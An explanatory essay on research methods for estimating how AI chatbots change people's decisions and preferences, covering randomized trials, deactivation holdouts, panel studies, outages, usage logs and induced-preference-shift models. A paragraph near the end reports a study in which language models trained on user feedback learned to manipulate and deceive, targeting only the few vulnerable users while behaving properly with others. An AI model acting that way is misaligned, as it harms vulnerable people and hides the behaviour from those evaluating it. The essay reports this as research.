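Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economics experts had predicted a 39% saving and machine learning experts 38%.

Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. According to the trial's average, a task that lasted 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 minutes without it. A developer who believed in a 20% saving would have estimated 149 minutes, wrongly concluding that the task would have taken longer without AI.

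Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they had a fair idea of which tasks were long. But they misjudged the difference AI made, despite having worked both ways for weeks. If people can misjudge AI's effect on something as concrete as minutes, we should be wary when someone like Ruth tells us what she would have decided without her chatbot.

The 19% itself is now history. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which later models have far surpassed.

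### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers returning from the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger.

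The main reason is that more developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

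Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 with it. The other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial because the coin flip might assign them to be done without AI, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Holding tasks back leaves the comparison fair because it happens before the coin flip, but it limits the comparison to tasks where AI matters less. Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. This makes the comparison unfair, because if people abandon the hardest tasks only when AI is forbidden, the average time without AI looks too short.

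A developer without AI might also never start a 20-hour task. The tool has then changed what people choose to work on, and the hours saved overstate its value. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value in a survey published in May. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. On one version of the value question, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

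METR's latest estimates rest on the kind of self-assessment that its first trial discredited, as METR itself warns. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Better trials are possible, but each of METR's proposals has a drawback. Setting everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but those tasks may not resemble the developers' real work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent this, but even fewer people would volunteer, and the estimate would be less precise. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to comply. METR would also like to offer people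 money to give up AI for a month and actually take it away from some of them. That could be expensive, since its median respondent claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month.

### Who agrees to stop

Most ordinary users ask for much less. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 US users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a hypothetical payment, set randomly for each person between $1 and $500. Half of users would have accepted about $11, but 12% refused even $500. Frequency of use was the best predictor of a high price.

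Volunteers for a deactivation trial will tend to be people who can easily do without the tool. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users refuse the payment to stop using it, and the chatbot makes them 20 percentage points more likely to resign, but makes everyone else only 5 points more likely. The trial will measure an effect of 5 points, when the average over all users is 8. Ruth, who talks to her chatbot most evenings, would probably refuse the payment and be left out of the trial.

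Raising the payment would bring in more of these people, but a large sum could affect the decision. Someone who has just earned several hundred dollars for avoiding chatbots may find it a little easier to leave a job.

People who agree to stop using a tool may also not follow through. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 survey of Facebook users in which 170 people who had said they would leave for a month at a given price received real offers at that price. Only 113 left for the month, although some of the others may have missed the email.

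### Other assistants and other people

A person who loses one chatbot can open another. The respondents in *What is Generative AI Worth?* used 2.6 AI products on average. If a company withholds only its own chatbot, it learns how that product changes decisions compared with whatever people use instead, including rival chatbots. The company may want to know that, but the measured effect could be close to zero even if chatbots in general had a large influence.

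Researchers who want a holdout group to use no AI have to check that its members comply. Zhao and colleagues could see messages sent from a participant's ChatGPT account on any device, but they would know about a different assistant used on a phone only if the participant told them. As far as the researchers could tell, 81% of participants in the 14-day group who completed the final survey complied fully. AI also appears in search results and customer service, where people may not think of it as AI.

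Other people's use is harder to block. If Ruth gives up her chatbot and asks her sister for advice, her sister may ask a chatbot and pass on the answer. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 7.7% of the 14-day group's written comments mentioned turning to people instead of AI, and nobody recorded where those people got their answers. Chatbots can also influence Ruth without anyone giving her advice. If they have encouraged three of her colleagues to resign, she may resign too without having used one herself.

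Such spillover usually makes a holdout more like the users, so the measured effect underestimates chatbots' overall effect. It is still a fair estimate of what Ruth's own use adds while everyone around her keeps using chatbots.

The gap between these two quantities grows as more people adopt AI. The share of US adults using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025, according to figures cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues argue that as non-users become scarcer, it will get harder to study AI by introducing it to new users, and deactivation may be increasingly needed alongside such experiments. But neither deactivation nor an ordinary trial can recreate the world before chatbots. A developer who gives up AI in 2026 may be working on a project that nobody would have started without it. The holdout then shows how one person manages without AI in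 a workplace built around it, not how people worked before it existed.

### Assigning whole offices or regions

To keep a participant's friends and colleagues off the tool too, researchers can randomize groups instead of individuals. They might take the chatbot away from everyone in half of a company's offices, or launch it in some towns before others.

The price is a much larger sample. People in the same office share a manager, a pay scale and a local job market, so their decisions tend to resemble one another, and each additional person provides less new information. The required number of people rises by a factor of

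1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of people studied in each group and ρ is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between groups. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,560 people on each side when researchers randomize individuals. With offices of 50 people and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so each side needs about 5,400 people in 108 offices. With 1,000 people from each town, even a ρ of 0.01 raises the number to about 17,000 people in 17 towns on each side. With so few towns, one factory closure could noticeably distort the result.

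Assigning by region also has a practical advantage. Websites often assign people to versions using cookies, small files that identify a browser, so someone with a phone and a laptop may see both versions. *Measuring Ad Effectiveness Using Geo Experiments*, a paper from Google, gives this as a reason to assign advertising by region instead. But regions don't fully separate the groups either, since people commute and Ruth's closest friend may live in another town.

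Researchers can measure the spillover from colleagues' chatbot use by varying the share of people in each office who lose the chatbot. Suppose 30% of employees who keep it resign. Among those who lose it, 22% resign in offices where a tenth of staff lose it, and 18% resign in offices where nine-tenths do. An ordinary holdout in an office full of users would give an estimate of 30 − 22 = 8 percentage points for the chatbot's influence. Comparing users with people in offices that have almost no chatbots gives 30 − 18 = 12 points, and the additional 4 points come from colleagues' use.

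### Holdouts run by companies

Technology companies are well placed to run holdouts because they control which version of a product each user gets. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned a small share of new accounts to see almost no advertisements, and by 2022 this group made up 0.5% of all users. Because these people never had the ordinary version, this is a rare holdout whose members didn't have to give anything up.

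*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* compared 13,449 Facebook users who saw no ads with 39,717 ordinary users. The median payment users required to give up Facebook for a month was $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that ads do users little harm on balance. But they surveyed only people still active on Facebook. If ads had driven away the users who hated them most, the survey would make ads look more tolerable than they are.

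A chatbot company could run a similar holdout for a single feature, such as memory, by leaving it off for a few new users from the start. It couldn't easily withhold the whole chatbot, because people who sign up and get nothing will go elsewhere.

Google has used long experiments to find out how users change over time. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes showing two groups different ads, or different numbers of ads, for about three months, then giving both groups the same version. Any difference in how often they then click must come from what they saw earlier. The same method would show whether using a more flattering chatbot for three months changes how people decide, by comparing them with a control group once both groups are using the ordinary version.

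The drawback is that researchers learn nothing until the end. Hohnhold and colleagues solved this by also giving the new version to a fresh random set of users each day, for that day only. Comparing each day's set with the long-term group shows how the long-term users' habits are changing. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Short experiments might have suggested that more ads would earn more money.

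A short trial can miss much of an effect. In their study of Facebook ads, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe an experiment on the music service Pandora that varied the number of audio ads for 21 months. They report that listeners were three times as sensitive to the ads as they would have appeared from one month's data.

Long holdouts are a burden even for companies with very many users. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023), which draws on two experiments with over a million users each on the Chinese app WeChat, points out that such holdouts tie up users the company could include in other tests and can delay product changes.

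## Following the same people over time

Holdouts are hard to run because people who like their chatbots rarely agree to give them up. Panel studies avoid this problem by letting people use chatbots as much as they want. Researchers measure the same people repeatedly and check whether users change differently from non-users.

### A panel study inside a randomized trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person a form of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a topic (personal matters, non-personal matters or anything the person liked). Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Surveys measured their loneliness, contact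 with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

In the updated version of the paper, neither the form nor the topic had a significant effect on these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of form or topic.

The finding about form and topic is sound because it relies on random assignment. About 327 people were assigned to each form, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between two forms, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting answers. A difference of 0.22 is twice the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks. But everyone had a chatbot, so the random assignment can't show how any of these people would have felt without one.

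The finding about heavy use isn't causal, even though it comes from a randomized trial, because nobody randomized how much people talked. Here is an invented case in which talking to a chatbot has no effect on loneliness, scored from 0 to 100:

| | Share of participants | Share of them who use the chatbot heavily | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a bad month | 50% | 70% | 60 |
| Having a good month | 50% | 20% | 40 |

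Most heavy users are having a bad month, so their average loneliness is 55.6, compared with 45.5 for light users. The lottery gives every group about the same mix of good and bad months, so each group averages about 50 and the trial correctly finds no effect. Measuring loneliness on the first day doesn't remove the 10-point difference if the bad months began on the fifth day. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) similarly notes that isolation may be a result of using an assistant, a reason for using it, or both.

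Researchers need to randomly assign who uses an AI to isolate the effect of using it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to a companion chatbot or a control group for 21 days and found no significant effect on their social lives. But with about 90 people in each group, they would probably have missed any effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

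Shi and colleagues' month-long study, which found that personal conversations shifted preferences towards AI, appears to be the same experiment as Fang's. Both had the same number of people, the same partner and the same three kinds of topic. To the extent that random assignment determined who had personal conversations, that shift is causal evidence, unlike the finding about heavy use.

### Using non-users to estimate what users would have done

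A panel study builds its baseline from what users said earlier and how much non-users changed over the same period. Suppose researchers ask people in January and again in December whether they would save or invest a spare $1,000, and some of them take up a chatbot in between. These are invented shares who would save it:

| | January | December | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using a chatbot | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
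| Never used one | 60% | 64% | +4 points |

The *difference-in-differences* estimate is the users' change minus the non-users' change:

effect = (60 − 50) − (64 − 60) = 6 percentage points

The researchers assume that without the chatbot, 50 + 4 = 54% of the users would have saved the money. Simpler comparisons give very different answers. Chatbots seem to make people 4 points less cautious if we look only at the December figures, but 10 points more cautious if we look only at how the users changed.

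The calculation depends on *parallel trends*, the assumption that without the chatbot both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups don't need to start at the same level, which is useful because users differ from non-users in many ways. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 US residents twice over a year and found more use among men, younger adults, graduates and people with higher incomes. Such differences in where people start cancel out unless they also affect how people change. Younger people, for example, switch jobs more often whatever tools they use.

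Researchers usually check the assumption by looking at whether the groups followed similar trends before anyone adopted the tool. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) did this for software developers at one company, counting the batches of code they submitted each month. The differences before adoption were mostly small, but in an analysis limited to adopters, output dipped by about 16% two months before they took up AI. If people tend to try a new tool when work is going badly, some of their later improvement is a recovery that would have happened anyway.

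### Losing a job

In the savings example, the chatbot may have had no effect. Suppose share prices fell during the year, which raised everyone's chance of saving by 2 percentage points. Losing a job raised it by another 40 points. Many people who lost a job started using a chatbot for help with applications, so 20% of the new users had lost a job, compared with 5% of the non-users.

| | Change from falling share prices | Change from job losses | Total change |
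|---|---|---|---|
| Started using a chatbot | +2 | 20% × 40 = +8 | +10 |
| Never used one | +2 | 5% × 40 = +2 | +4 |

The figures match the earlier table, but the whole apparent 6-point effect comes from job losses. Adjusting for the January answers can't correct for this, because people lost their jobs after giving them. Surveys from previous years can't either, since the two groups might have followed the same trend for a decade until the layoffs started.

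If the survey includes a question about job losses, researchers can limit the comparison to people who kept their jobs. Among them, both groups moved by 2 points, which gives the correct effect of zero. But this works only if researchers think to ask about whatever else could have caused the change. A rumour of layoffs could make people both more careful with money and more likely to consult a chatbot, and few surveys include a question about rumours.

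Adjusting for job loss can also cause an error. Suppose Ruth's chatbot did persuade her to resign, and she became careful with money because she no longer had a salary. Some of her caution is then due to the chatbot. A researcher who compares her only with other people who have left their jobs will miss that part of its influence.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares households by how exposed their 2021 web browsing was to generative AI, rather than by whether they adopted ChatGPT. Exposure is roughly how much of that browsing a chatbot could have helped with or replaced. More exposed households were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later, so exposure serves the same purpose as the invitation in an encouragement design.

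Using browsing from 2021 avoids bias from people who take up a chatbot because they have lost their job, since a job lost in 2023 can't have changed what someone browsed in 2021. The results could still be biased if job losses hit the more exposed households harder. Technology companies laid off many people in late 2022 and 2023, and programmers had probably spent much of 2021 on the kinds of website that ChatGPT could replace. The analysis compares households of similar age and income in the same region, but this could still mean comparing a programmer with an accountant.

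### Loneliness before and after chatbot use

Few panel studies have followed chatbot users' decisions. The best example is probably Baldinger's study of investors whose portfolios shifted towards index funds around the time they started using an AI assistant, although they chose when to start. Longer panels have mostly measured how people feel. One followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and separated seeking advice from other uses of ChatGPT, but it measured their well-being, not their decisions (*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*).

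The most informative of these panels comes from Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. According to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026), 2,149 people answered at least once, and 26% to 30% of participants at each survey had recently used chatbots for social purposes, including asking for advice on life decisions.

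With repeated surveys, researchers can test which change tends to come first. In a simple version,

isolation now = a × (isolation four months ago) + b × (chatbot use four months ago) + other factors

If b is positive, people who used chatbots more ended up more isolated than their earlier isolation alone would predict. Swapping isolation and chatbot use tests the opposite direction. When Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, isolation and chatbot use each predicted a later increase in the other. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't predict a later loss of connection.

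Measuring use before the outcome doesn't fully rule out *reverse causation*, in which the outcome, or something leading to it, causes the use. Suppose someone's friends are moving away, and their isolation score rises from 20 to 40 to 60 over three surveys. Around the second survey, they start talking to a chatbot because they already feel lonely. Their use precedes and predicts the rise from 40 to 60, but the friends would have left anyway. Similarly, Ruth began discussing her job eight weeks before she resigned, perhaps because she was already leaning towards leaving.

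Folk and Dunn tracked some major life events, including moves, breakups and becoming a parent, and found that these weren't followed by more chatbot use. That makes a few of the alternative explanations less likely, though they call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI made people slightly less lonely, which supports the panel's finding that use increases loneliness. Here too, the result depends on what AI use is compared with. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, an experiment with students that Dunn co-authored found that talking to a random fellow student reduced loneliness most, and that a supportive chatbot did no better than writing a journal. A chatbot could therefore leave people lonelier than human company would, but no lonelier than writing a journal would.

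### People who leave the panel and people who never use AI

Only 979 of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of people who use Character.AI to talk to AI characters, lost a larger share of its participants. Of 1,182 users, 439 (37.1%) answered again about a year later. The study links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being.

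If the 439 people who returned had lost 2 points of well-being on average and the other 743 had gained 1.2, the average for the whole group would have barely changed. People who had gained might drop out of a study of AI companions. For example, someone who has found a partner and deleted the app may see no reason to answer a survey about it.

*Living with AI Companions* uses a *Heckman correction*, which first models who returns and then uses that model to adjust for unmeasured differences between those who did and those who didn't. It works best when something affects whether people return but not how they feel, such as how many reminders they happened to receive. Otherwise, the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the shape of the statistical distributions. The researchers counted chatbot use as zero for the 108 returners who had stopped using chatbots, and the results were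 similar when they left these people out.

*Panel conditioning* is the effect of repeated questions on the people who answer them. It cancels out of the difference-in-differences calculation only if it is the same for users and non-users. It may not be, because asking non-users about chatbots every few months may lead some of them to try one. Researchers can add new people to the panel and compare their answers with those of long-standing members. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) shows that this comparison separates out only part of the conditioning, and that the size of that part depends on how often new people join and how long the researchers follow them.

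As more people adopt chatbots, the remaining non-users are also increasingly unusual. A panel studying resignations can't learn much from non-users who have retired.

At the company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, almost every developer had adopted AI by early 2026, and the few who hadn't were also producing more than before. Subtracting their increase from the adopters' increase is correct if non-adopters sped up because management was pressing everyone to, but it understates AI's effect if they sped up because colleagues with AI were helping them. Leaving non-adopters out is worse, because the analysis then can't separate AI's effect from whatever else was raising output. Without them, output nine months after adoption appeared to be 1.99 times as high, well above the estimate that included them.

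Early adopters are a poor substitute for non-users. Suppose AI raises output by 5 points in the first quarter of use and by another 5 in the second. A developer who adopts in April gains 5 points that quarter, but so does a colleague who adopted in January. Comparing their gains gives an estimated effect of zero. Newer statistical methods avoid this by predicting each adopter's output only from people who haven't adopted yet, but eventually no such people are left.

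### When everyone loses access at once

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Economists call an event like this a *natural experiment*, because people's own circumstances don't determine who has the tool. Italians lost access on the same day whether they had just been fired or promoted. Researchers could therefore compare how decisions changed in Italy and in Spain that April without worrying that people who chose to stop using ChatGPT differed from those who kept using it.

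This only partly fixes the panel design. Italians could get round the block or use another chatbot. Anything else that happened in Italy but not in Spain that month would be mistaken for an effect of the ban. Like a deactivation trial, the comparison measures the effect of losing a chatbot rather than the effect of never having had one. Four weeks is also too short to show whether someone would have made a different big decision, because they could postpone it until the ban ended.

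Outages are shorter but happen repeatedly. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used them to study stock markets. During eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower than average, according to SMU, their university in Singapore at the time. Eight outages are less likely than one to coincide only with quiet afternoons. If ChatGPT fails when demand is highest, and demand is highest on busy trading days, the true effect could be larger than 6%.

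WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study of both which trades people made and how many. Soon after ChatGPT's release, small investors began trading more in line with "AI sentiment", roughly the view of a stock that an AI would give. This pattern faded during ChatGPT outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, were already following AI sentiment before the release, probably because they had similar tools.

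Together, these results are good evidence that ChatGPT affected when and how people traded. But a trader who makes the same decision and only waits until evening to buy the shares also adds to the drop in volume. Outages are much less useful for studying slower decisions, since a few hours without a chatbot would hardly affect whether Ruth resigns.

The release of ChatGPT was itself a sudden change in access. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum and found that liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative after the release. But most of the world gained access at once, so there are few people without access to compare them with. The release also came three weeks after the US midterm elections, which may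 have affected the comments. And if people let a chatbot write some of their comments, the forum could polarize without anyone changing their mind.

### What usage records reveal

AI companies' conversation records contain far more data than any survey. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment", which they define as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgments that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values.

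Because transcripts rarely show what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential if, for example, the AI confirms a delusion or the user hands over many of their decisions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, though this is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

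The records are more detailed than any survey could be. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send its words unchanged. The records are well suited to finding where influence might be happening, and so where a trial would be most useful. But they show only what people did with Claude, so they contain no baseline for what those people would have done without it.

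Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user returning to say that a message the AI drafted "wasn't me". They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and consider their rates a likely lower bound, since most people who regret something won't come back to report it. That is a reasonable lower bound on how often people act against their values, but not on how often Claude caused them to. People also regret messages they write themselves, and someone who sends an angry AI-drafted text to an ex might have sent an angrier one alone.

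The researchers measure disempowerment against the user's own values, not against what the user would have decided without AI. If Ruth values security and resigns on impulse, she acts against her values whether or not a chatbot encouraged her. If a chatbot gives her accurate information that changes her mind, it has influenced her without disempowering her.

Usage records don't easily show change over time either. Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The timing matched the release of new Claude models, but they don't attribute the rise to the models, because different kinds of people may have started rating conversations, or users may have come to trust AI more. They analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons,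 so they couldn't check whether the same people had changed.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues want researchers to collect conversations over long periods, together with measures of what happens to the users (*Long-term Measurements*, 2026). These records would show what a chatbot told Ruth in the weeks before she resigned, and whether similar users resigned after hearing something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may talk to a chatbot differently if they know researchers are logging their conversations. For example, Ruth might well leave out the part about her manager.

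## Estimating how preferences would have changed anyway

As non-users become scarcer, researchers find it harder to observe how users' preferences would have changed without an assistant. They can try to use a model of how preferences change to predict this instead. The difference between what users want now and what the model predicts they would have wanted without the assistant is an estimate of the drift the assistant induced.

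The idea comes largely from research on recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see online. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022) proposed that companies predict how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before releasing it. They were worried about systems trained to maximize long-term engagement. If people with strong tastes click more reliably than people with mixed ones, such a system can increase engagement by giving people strong tastes. The company's usual figures wouldn't reveal this, because people whose tastes have changed still click.

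### Predicting preferences under a random recommender

The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of which items each user saw and which they chose.
2. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly.
3. Train a neural network to infer each user's current preferences from their history, so that the rule predicts their next choice well. By doing this at every point in thousands of histories, the network learns how preferences change as people see different items.
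4. Simulate a different recommender. It shows a simulated user some items, the model predicts the user's choice and new preferences, and the cycle repeats.

In the experiments, the rule was that the chance of choosing an item is proportional to

(how common the item is in the list) × e^(β × its value to the user)

where β measures how consistently people choose what they value. If β is 1 and two items are equally common, people are about 2.7 times as likely to choose the one they value 1 point more. If β is really higher than researchers assume, they will mistake consistent choices for strong preferences.

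To decide which preference changes a recommender is responsible for, Carroll and colleagues needed a neutral baseline. Ideally, this would be how people's preferences would change if they could see and take in everything available. Nobody can do that, so they used a recommender that picks items at random and called the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*. Random selection removes the influence of the recommender's objective, but it still differs from having no recommender, when people might search for themselves, ask a friend or close the app. A random feed also depends on what the catalogue contains.

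The researchers then trained recommenders to do well on three measures at once: how much users value the items they choose, how much they would have valued those items under their initial preferences, and how much they would have valued them if their preferences had shifted naturally. A recommender scores lower if it leads people to choose things they would not otherwise have wanted.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Here are the scores for two recommenders that plan for the long term:

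| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender pulled users towards one set of tastes, and they chose things they would otherwise have disliked. The other recommender avoided this but got about 30% less engagement. Its success in avoiding the shift is unsurprising, since the researchers had trained it on the same measures they used to judge it.

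Researchers studying real people would have to estimate their natural preferences, which is a harder test of the method. When scored against estimated rather than true natural preferences, the engagement-only recommender got 2.05 instead of −1.09, and the other recommender got 3.88 instead of 4.57. The ranking was right, but the estimated gap between them was 1.83, about a third of the true 5.66. The estimates would have been good enough for a company to choose the better recommender, but badly wrong as a measure of influence.

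The simulated users were also simpler than real ones. They tended to adopt whichever preferences were most convenient given what they expected to see, and the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulating them. Carroll and colleagues expect real preferences to depend on many other things, including people's beliefs about the world, and expect estimating those preferences to require far more data.

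They also describe a version for people already influenced by earlier recommenders. The researchers work backwards from later choices to estimate what someone wanted at the start, then predict forwards from there under a different recommender. Predicting from the person's current preferences would treat the earlier influence as their own taste. Ruth would need this version, because eight weeks of conversations have already shaped what she wants.

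### Twelve points of drift, four of them induced

Suppose an investor rates their interest in a cautious investment from 0 to 100. The rating starts at 50 and reaches 62 after six months with an AI assistant. A model predicts that it would have reached 58 without the assistant.

preference drift = 62 − 50 = 12

induced drift = 62 − 58 = 4

The other 8 points would have happened anyway. But the 4 is only as good as the 58, because any error in the prediction passes straight into the result:

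| True score without the assistant | True induced drift | Error in the estimate of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 7 | 3 too low |
| 58 | 4 | none |
| 61 | 1 | 3 too high |
| 65 | −3 | 7 too high |

A 3-point error in the prediction is only about 5% of the predicted 58, but it is 75% of the estimated 4-point influence. Measuring the 62 more precisely doesn't correct this error. Studying more investors averages out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error the model makes for everyone. For example, if researchers trained the model on years of rising share prices and prices then fell, most investors might have reached 65 on their own. The researchers would then conclude that the assistant had made people more cautious when it had made them less cautious.

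People's answers are hard to predict even over short periods. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the choices in sessions spread over up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same question 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some appeared to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random. Models made more errors in predicting the choices of the least stable people, and those errors increased over time.

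Random variation largely cancels out in a group's average, but in one person it can easily hide a 4-point drift caused by the assistant. Researchers who fit a model to someone's answers in January should also trust its predictions less by June.

### From clicks to conversations

Carroll's method needs a list of options and a record of what each person picked, and conversations with a chatbot rarely provide either. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with users' changing preferences, avoids this problem by using simulated users. Its designers generate life events that change what a user wants, and later conversations mention the events without stating the new preferences. The designers therefore know when and why each preference changed, which they point out is unknown in real conversations.

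Researchers can also take a model of preference change from existing theory instead of learning one from data. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives the example of biased assimilation, in which people update their beliefs towards what they already think. Using a theory requires less data, but the baseline depends on which theory the researchers choose.

An average can also hide large effects on a few users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved properly with everyone else. If an assistant shifted the preferences of 2% of its users by 50 points and didn't affect the rest, the average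 induced drift would be 1 point, which a study could easily miss or dismiss.

Some newer studies measure change in real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, asked whether it still represented their preferences, and let them edit it. This measures drift but not its cause, and seeing an old answer may make people stick to it. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people asked a language model for advice every day for five days. Several changes over that time came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. The study separated these effects by giving one group a model without personalisation, but it had no group without AI.

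The clearest evidence that language models cause drift still comes from random assignment, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments on choosing between an AI and a human. Participants made that choice right after the conversation, so the shift towards AI might have been brief. That is one reason Shi and colleagues later ran their 28-day study.

### Modelling unaided decisions and unaided work

Researchers have also modelled what people would do without AI in a single task, with no drift over time. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) had 202 people judge whether patients had diabetes, using six facts such as age and blood glucose. Participants were randomly assigned to work alone or with one of three kinds of AI help. The researchers used the 53 who worked alone to estimate how much weight people give each fact, then modelled the AI's influence as a change in those weights.

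Their model of unaided decisions correctly predicted 67.3% of the choices people made alone, which is better than chance but makes it a poor baseline for any one decision. Even if the AI had influenced nobody, about a third of people's decisions would differ from the model's predictions and so appear to have been changed by the AI. Comparing the averages of the randomized groups would avoid this error.

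The full model did better at predicting decisions made with AI, reaching 80% when people saw the AI's recommendation immediately. But this doesn't validate the baseline, because Li and colleagues estimated the AI's effect on each person from that person's assisted decisions, so errors in the baseline can be counted as part of that effect. For example, they found that immediate recommendations influenced reflective thinkers more than intuitive ones, but they used the same average baseline for both. If reflective thinkers are better at the task, they would agree more often with an AI that is right 87% of the time, whether or not it influenced them.

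Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimated unaided work instead of unaided decisions. They recorded 40 developers building web applications with AI tools and divided each recording into steps. For every step that involved AI, a language model wrote out what an average user would have had to do without it. The score is the share of steps saved:

offloading score = (steps without AI − steps with AI) / steps without AI

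In an example on the *Offloading Score* website, a developer accepts an AI's changes to make a game fit a phone screen. The model estimates that this one step replaced nine steps, a saving of 8/9, or 89%. Over whole sessions, the average score was 0.45 for developers with a one-hour limit and 0.31 for those with four hours. Earlier studies had found that people rely more on tools when they are rushed, so the researchers expected this difference.

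Human raters found more than 85% of a sample of the imagined steps plausible, but this developer might not have taken those steps. Suppose a session takes 150 steps and the model estimates 273 without AI, giving a score of 0.45. If the developer would have needed only 220, the score should be 0.32, about the average for people with four hours. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that senior and junior developers might work very differently, and suggest personalising the estimate in future.

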